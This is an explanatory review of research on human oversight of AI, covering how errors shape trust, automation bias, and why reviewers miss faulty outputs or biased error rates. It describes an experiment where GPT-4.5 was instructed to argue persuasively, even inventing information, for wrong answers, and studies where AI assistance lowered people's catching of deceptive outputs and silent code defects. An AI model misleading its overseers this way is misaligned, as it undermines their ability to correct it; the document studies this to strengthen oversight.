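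The less reasonable failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other failures did, and their stated trust by 75% more. Afterwards, everyone could choose a link to Dewey or a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable failures and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the result for later use is much less secure than the result for the links. But because the answers were equally useless in both groups, this is good evidence that the strangeness of an error can drive users away.

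### When easy-task errors cost no more

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same pattern with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and tried to predict each result. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the error rate.

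Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The bid decided whether a person bought but didn't affect the price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant and did not grow with more errors. However, the estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be a few cents, about as much as two extra errors lowered the bid, so the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful penalty for failing easy tasks.

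The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. Between one error and five, that value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. Still, these bids don't suggest that people abandon a system at the first mistake.

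There are several possible reasons why the easy-task penalty was clear with Dewey and not here:

- **The summary.** Anthis and colleagues' participants had just read the tool's error rate when they made their bids. Dewey's users had only five conversations to go on, and the last two were failures.
- **The pattern of errors.** The diagrams appeared in order of complexity, roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and the errors came together at one end. A participant could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams and worked on complex ones.
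- **The stakes.** Participants risked money on every bid, whereas both of Dewey's links were free, so a slight loss of trust could change someone's choice of link. But Dreyfuss and Raux also paid people for accurate predictions in the maths experiment, and difficulty still affected them.
- **The strangeness of the errors.** A botched diagram with three boxes is a failure on an easy task, but it's less bizarre than advice on baby food for someone shopping for a car seat.

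Anthis and colleagues emphasise how predictable the errors were. They distinguish *alignment*, whether a tool fails where the user expected it to, from *clarity*, how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, but people rely on it because they know its limits. If they are right, an error on an easy task should reduce trust most when it leaves people unsure what else the tool might get wrong. This explanation fits both experiments, but Anthis and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results and have suggested a follow-up to test it.

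Their other measures give some support to the original prediction. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of AI's usefulness to them more than errors on hard ones did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This analysis was exploratory, but it's plausible that people who have heard many stories about AI failing at simple things are no longer surprised when it does. If so, these errors may stand out less as people become more familiar with AI.

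### Errors made with confidence

Some systems show a confidence figure with each answer. The figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. When a system is confident and wrong, the user gets a bad answer and also learns that the confidence figure can fail to warn them of a mistake.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence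 between 70% and 100%.

The group that saw five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw none. They also judged fewer answers correctly, 78% against 89%. Another group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence, and their bets fell by less. But the mismatch cost them almost as much money. After the five unusual questions, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

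Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, and could win just as much by correctly calling an answer wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat these bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but a low bet means that someone no longer felt able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. For a reviewer, this uncertainty may be worse than knowing that a system is often wrong.

A single confident error had a much smaller effect, lowering bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, while seven or nine caused no further drop. The large effect came from a run of confident errors, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that one error is enough to cause it.

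People's bets recovered more slowly than their ability to tell when the AI was right. By the last 20 questions, those who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group.

The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Dreyfuss and Raux cite 2024 work by Vafa and colleagues, in which people used a language model's performance in maths to judge its ability in physics but not in literature. The two results may be compatible, because Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants had learned that the system's confidence figures were unreliable, and those figures appeared beside both types of question.

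### Early errors and recovery

Tolmeijer and colleagues studied trust over a longer period. In three sessions held two days apart, their 201 participants searched a housing website for the one home out of 12 that met all of a client's requirements. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion, which was either always correct or always wrong within a session. Eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible sequence of sessions with correct or wrong suggestions, and participants rated their trust in the system after each session.

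Among people who had only one good session, those who had it first reported more trust, averaged over the three days, than those who had it last. Average trust among those who had it last was not statistically higher than among people who had three bad sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but part of the difference may come from averaging. If some trust carries over, a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only the last one. Comparing groups with the same kind of final session would better isolate the lasting effect of a first impression.

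People who had two good sessions reported similar average trust whatever order the sessions came in. When the bad session came first, trust rose after each of the next two. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the system was learning. This would fit with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, in which people rated humans as better than models at learning from mistakes, since a system that seems to improve would no longer have that disadvantage.

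Recovery may have been easier here because people could check the advice by opening the suggested home and comparing it with the client's list. Participants who asked for a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong. Time may also have helped. Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment took under seven minutes on average, so the "slow recovery" they describe took place over a few dozen questions, and they note that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

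Following a system and regretting it seems to have a separate effect on trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust generally grew as they saw an AI perform accurately, but dropped on the next task if they had followed it and done worse as a result. Their own performance then suffered too. These exploratory analyses suggest that two people could see the same number of errors and end up with different levels of trust, depending on which errors they had acted on.

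A system doesn't necessarily gain trust by fixing someone else's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions failed to notice an invalid course. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but the mistake reduced trust in the adviser, and people who saw the AI help correct the mistake did not trust the AI more.

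### Blame that spreads to other systems

An error can also lower people's opinion of systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

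The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps of about half a point with stories about social security payments and fraud detection. The participants in the fraud study worked or had trained in technology, so the effect isn't confined to people who know little about computers.

None of these three studies included a group that read about no failure. Participants might have expected more mistakes from a benefits algorithm than from a person even before reading the article. A further study partly addressed this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 versus 4.77. People also rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. Participants'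 scores on a 16-question test about AI did not significantly affect the gap.

Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be so alike, because agencies build their own or buy from different suppliers. When they told participants in another study that the algorithms had little in common, the extra spread of blame disappeared. Someone who hears about a failure at another office could therefore first ask whether the two systems share a supplier or a model.

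*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) offers a different explanation for a similar effect. It reports four experiments on how people generalise from one AI system's error to other systems, and attributes the effect to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If the earlier explanation is right and staff think all algorithms are alike, the benefit office could reassure them by explaining how model B differs from model A. But if they think no algorithm learns, it would do better to show them that the supplier had corrected the fault.

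## Why do reviewers accept outputs that are wrong?

Reviewers usually have to find errors for themselves, and in several of the experiments below they missed more than half. Some barely looked, while others checked the wrong thing or found the system's answer more convincing than their own.

### Pilots and automated monitors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. Those who had only the flight instruments did better, with a far higher response rate.

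People might miss events on a simulator simply because monitoring is dull. Skitka tested this by comparing performance on the same events with and without the aid, and concluded that the aid caused the omission errors. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose an aid raises people's success rate by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 when it doesn't. It helps overall only if it fails on fewer than one event in 21. Researchers choose the failure rate in an experiment, so the result that people did better without the aid doesn't automatically apply to a cockpit where the aid fails far less often.

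Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, in *Automation bias* (1998), studied pilots trained on "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. This was an after-the-fact analysis, so it may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

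Some pilots also "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. If the same happens in the benefit office, a caseworker who signed a wrong refusal could sincerely report having found support for it in the file, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they had checked.

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt tested two common safeguards in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Adding a second person reduced neither commission errors nor omission errors. Training people about automation bias reduced only commission errors, which makes sense because a recommendation prompts people to apply what they have learned, while a missing warning doesn't. A trained caseworker might question a recommended refusal and still overlook a forged payslip that the system had not flagged.

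Reliability can make people worse monitors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people noticed fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both poor monitoring and automation bias in terms of attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a task that a trusted system seems to be handling. That is often a sensible use of limited time, but it makes them less likely to notice when the system fails.

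A reviewer may never look at the information that contradicts the system's output, may see the contradiction and explain it away, or may look at the information without taking it in. A log of which documents a caseworker opened would reveal only the first of these failures.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The effect can be very large when a system suggests a specific answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

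Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Expertise helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms. These gaps compare good advice with bad advice. If the correct suggestions improved accuracy relative to no advice, the wrong ones reduced it by less than the gaps.

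Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but serious errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

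Three assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had planted errors. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 after using a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores, such as differences between the participants or the cases. With only 22 doctors in each group, such influences can easily shift a result by a few points.

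The 14-point average gap across all six cases also understates the effect of the errors, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not be misled by its advice, so the gap among those who read it was probably larger still.

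Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes might do just as badly, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a person. We therefore can't conclude from the trial that doctors accepted the wrong advice because it came from an AI system. The source can matter, as Goulas and colleagues found with teachers and harsh marks, but much of the effect in the doctors' trial may come from reading a plausible wrong answer.

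The trial can't show whether doctors would do better without AI advice either, because the control group also had ChatGPT's advice, without the planted errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial that made this comparison. Doctors who could consult a language model scored 27.5 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so some of them probably disregarded good answers. A hospital that banned the model because of Qazi and colleagues' results could easily end up with more wrong diagnoses. It would do better to look for ways to make doctors more selective about which advice they accept. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of one such measure with 72 doctors.

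### How a steady average can hide a falling catch rate

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied judgements closer to those that overseers of AI make. Their 416 participants answered a total of 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

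In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, filled in answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall, people were 62.5% accurate without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's and 64.5% with Gemini's. A manager who saw only those figures would conclude that the assistance made little difference. But the results look very different when the questions are split by whether the model's own answer was right:

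| Human accuracy | Sonnet's possible answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

People agreed with Sonnet more often when they had its help, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions Sonnet got right, which added about 4.8 points to their overall accuracy. It fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracted about 5.6, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, people answered about 500 correctly without its help and about 280 with it.

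A reviewer is most useful on the questions the model gets wrong, because a correct human answer changes nothing when the model is right. People with Sonnet's help were less accurate than Sonnet alone, at 61.7% against 65.3%. An organisation that used their answers instead of the model's would have paid for human review and got more errors.

Accuracy on the questions the model got wrong only approximates a catch rate, because people without help never saw the model's answer and so couldn't reject it. But anyone who answers such a question correctly knows enough to catch the error, and far fewer people answered correctly after getting help.

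The comparison is observational, because Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. On the robot questions, only 11 people worked without help, compared with 43 who had Gemini's, so a few unusually good or bad judges could have affected the result. On two of the eight sets of questions, the researchers scored versions of the models that could search the web, but the versions that helped participants could not, so the advice people read sometimes differed from the answer counted as the model's. Still, people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by 14 to 16 points with two different models and two kinds of help, so chance differences in who was recruited are less likely to explain the whole drop.

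Shi and colleagues tried to keep people from deferring to Sonnet by putting its possible answers in random order and hiding how confident it was in each. This didn't work well when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right. Among people who chose an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one on the questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred, both worse than choosing at random. Participants couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so the reasons it gave probably persuaded them.

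One of those questions involved two replies to someone who had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the person had seen. All three people without help chose that reply, as had the original user. Three people read an explanation from Sonnet that the movie question seemed out of place, and all three chose the other reply. So did the three who had Gemini's help, after it filled in an answer calling the movie question irrelevant. The researchers had left out the earlier conversation, so nobody could check whether the movie had come up before. But a careful reader might make the same criticism, which is presumably why it was persuasive.

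The pattern also appeared where a mistake could be dangerous. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, people were 89.7% accurate without help, 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini. They became more accurate on safe plans, so an office that checked only how smoothly its reviewers approved good outputs would see an improvement.

Shi and colleagues point to earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. Another option is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Both approaches would take more time, but they would preserve some of the independent answers that disappeared here.

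### When disagreeing takes more work

Reviewers may also accept an output because rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to flag the error. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

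Many organisations create this kind of imbalance without intending to. If the benefit office lets a caseworker approve a recommendation with one click but asks for a written justification to overrule it, rejecting takes more work than approving. The justification might prevent some false alarms, so removing it isn't obviously right. The office could ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither.

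Participants' attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything. But Beck and colleagues could not assign people to be sceptical, and the sceptics may have been more careful for other reasons. It doesn't follow that making staff distrust the system would improve their reviews.

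### Checks that could not expose the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what reviewers did before they accepted faulty work. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a *silent defect* in the last two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

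Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the code that was still defective.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through the participant's messages, tests and edits. Their counts show where the 43 failures happened:

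| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six of the failures came from people who did no checking beyond what the task required. More than half came from people whose extra checks were too general to reveal the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing the code on an example without a refund would produce the right total, but a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect because the balance should be zero.

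Some participants asked the agent to check its own work or to write the tests. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise they rely on the same system both to do the work and to identify what might be wrong with it. A caseworker who asks model B to double-check its income calculation for a seasonal worker has the same problem, since the model may repeat the calculation with the same faulty assumption.

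The results also varied by defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund problem, but only one fixed code that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 on both tasks. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors come up, and the rate for one kind of error may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

People who rated themselves as more proficient in the programming language fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. Successful participants took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, and spent a larger share of that time without typing. They may have been reading and thinking, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

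Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after seeing an obvious failure than before. If the short-lived effect is real, an obvious error makes reviewers check harder for about as long as it stays fresh in their minds, regardless of when the next error comes.

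Feedback on their own misses seemed to help more. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been right. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of those checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising what they had found. Practice and suspicion could each explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". Four of every six tasks had faulty code, far more than most working reviewers would expect, and reviewers who rarely meet an error may be less alert than these participants.

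### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Reviewers may not notice even when a system is wrong every time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people adjusted their trust to a language model's record only if someone told them the right answers.

In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. During the first four conversations, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

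The fifth conversation tested how much the students still trusted the assistant. It always disagreed with the student's original answer to a question the student had been very unsure about. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. So the students had learned from the assistant's record, but four wrong answers out of four did not make most of them ignore it.

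In the second experiment, another group of students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers. An assistant that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without feedback. Without feedback, people sided with the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. The 21% is much lower than the 61% in the first experiment, probably because the third tested people on questions they had felt sure about.

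These results suggest that people can learn from an AI's mistakes, but usually work in conditions that make this difficult. Trust generally started high and fell when people received evidence of mistakes. The students without feedback had seen just as many wrong answers, but had no way of knowing how many.

The experiments were a severe test because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent false information. Normal systems have no such instructions. The students also knew too little about most of the questions to spot a bad argument. Reviewers with expertise should do better, as the experienced radiologists and advanced programmers did. But people often use AI for questions they can't answer themselves, and this is the normal situation in scalable oversight.

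In the fourth experiment, people sided with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. This doesn't fully answer the objection that bad information misleads people whatever its source, because the model and the advisers wrote their own arguments, and the model's arguments may have been better. In the third experiment, a conversation with the model persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving its answer, so its explanations seem to have mattered as well as its label.

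Even students who knew the assistant was unreliable didn't know why. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated how often it was incorrect at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations. The distinction would matter to an overseer, because a system that makes mistakes needs repair, while one instructed to mislead will keep producing convincing falsehoods wherever they serve its purpose.

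Caseworkers in the benefit office are closer to the students without feedback. After they approve a refusal, the result of any appeal may arrive months later and go to a different department. If the applicant doesn't appeal, nobody may ever find out that the refusal was wrong. The office could provide feedback at modest cost by re-examining a random sample of each caseworker's approved decisions and telling them the results within days. This would help with errors that a full re-examination of one file can reveal, but not with those visible only across many files.

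## Can overseers notice an error that is spread over many cases?

Overseers usually can't notice such an error by reading individual cases, even carefully, because it shows up only as a difference between rates. In several of the studies below, people corrected many of a system's individual mistakes without noticing that anything was wrong with the system. In others, people went on to make the same mistakes themselves.

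### Equal counts, unequal rates

Suppose a supervisor in the benefit office picks 50 of model B's decisions at random and fully re-examines each one. On average, ten of the files will be rural. Model B gets 15% of rural applications wrong, so the supervisor can expect 1.5 errors among them. The other 40 files, with an error rate of 3.75%, also contain 1.5 errors on average. Anyone who looks only at the errors would think that both groups are equally affected, and a larger sample gives the same impression:

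| Files checked | Rural files | Rural errors | Other files | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 15 | 400 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 8,000 | 300 |

With 50 files, even dividing each count by the size of its group won't help much, because luck has a large effect on such small numbers. In about 37% of samples this size, the supervisor would find more errors among the other files than among the rural ones.

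A standard formula gives the number of files, n, that the supervisor needs from each group to tell two error rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 means that two groups with the same error rate would seem to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the supervisor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. For rates of 15% and 3.75%, n is about 100, and the supervisor could expect 15 errors in one group and about 4 in the other. A smaller gap takes many more files. If the rural error rate were 9% instead of 15%, the supervisor would need about 340 files from each group.

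This calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every error, but ordinary reviewers miss some. If they caught only a quarter of the errors in each group, they would need about 450 files per group to detect the same disparity. Someone must also think to compare rural applicants with everyone else. A caseworker reading a single refusal has no particular reason to sort the files by address rather than by age or type of job.

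### A classifier that got worse

Overseers face a similar problem when a system deteriorates, except that they have to compare its current error rate with its earlier one. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set it to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

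The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

Participants overruled the system often enough that they could have noticed it had changed. Each recording had only two possible answers, and the system was wrong about all of the last ten, so every correct answer contradicted it. Participants were right about 58% of those recordings on average, which means they rejected 58% of the system's recommendations. Their accuracy on the first ten was 81%, so they can't have rejected more than about 29% of those recommendations. Their disagreements with the system at least doubled, but most participants didn't report that it had changed.

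Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but in the last ten recordings this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The group's initial answers stayed about as accurate, but participants became less confident in them, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. By the end, average trust had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

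For the last ten recordings, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the wrong recommendations alone. Clinicians would also normally know more about the patient, and a real system might get worse more slowly or only some of the time. But a hospital couldn't safely assume that its doctors would report this kind of decline. It could learn more by counting how often they overrule the system each month, since a rising count is a warning even before anyone knows who was right.

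### Correcting the cases without finding the fault

The best evidence that people can resist a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

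For a time, a technical fault made the tool misread some inputs, often as zero, so it showed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

Of the cases the tool labelled mandatory, call workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others, so the call workers' extra caution was mostly justified.

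Call workers still had the original records and what the caller had told them, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience both probably helped, and they ask whether people trained after the tool was introduced would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones.

The workers could have made these decisions without suspecting the tool. A worker who hears a frightening account on the phone will probably ask for an investigation whatever the score is, and the correct score will tend to be high in such cases too. The tool displayed only the score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs, though they might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

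So overseers who judge each case well can protect many people without correcting the underlying fault. If the benefit office's caseworkers reversed half of model B's wrong rural refusals, those applicants would get their money, but the model would keep undervaluing seasonal work. The other half would still lose out unless someone counted the reversals by group and asked why so many rural refusals were being reversed.

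### Recommendations that favour one group

In the hotline cases, workers had information that could contradict a wrong score. A biased recommendation can be much harder to challenge when several answers are defensible. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who chose job candidates to interview. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were White, and another two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

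Each participant made one selection without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The moderate bias matched the average preferences of three real language models that the researchers had tested on résumés. Participants had to pick an odd number of candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one chose a majority from one side. These were the results for high-status jobs:

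| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, participants' choices matched the AI's recommendations a little less closely. For example, when about 77% of recommendations favoured White candidates, 70% of participants chose mostly White candidates. Wilson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two when the bias was moderate. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor sometimes followed them.

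Participants departed from the AI only when its bias was extreme. They may have noticed the bias, but some of these departures could have come from people who noticed nothing, because when an AI recommends White candidates every time, any independent choice shifts the result toward other candidates.

The experiment also gave people little chance to detect a pattern, because each person saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations. A recruiter who uses the same tool for a year would have far more evidence. But if the candidates were equally good, as they were in the experiment, no single choice would look wrong. The recruiter would have to compare selection rates across hundreds of applicants to see the bias.

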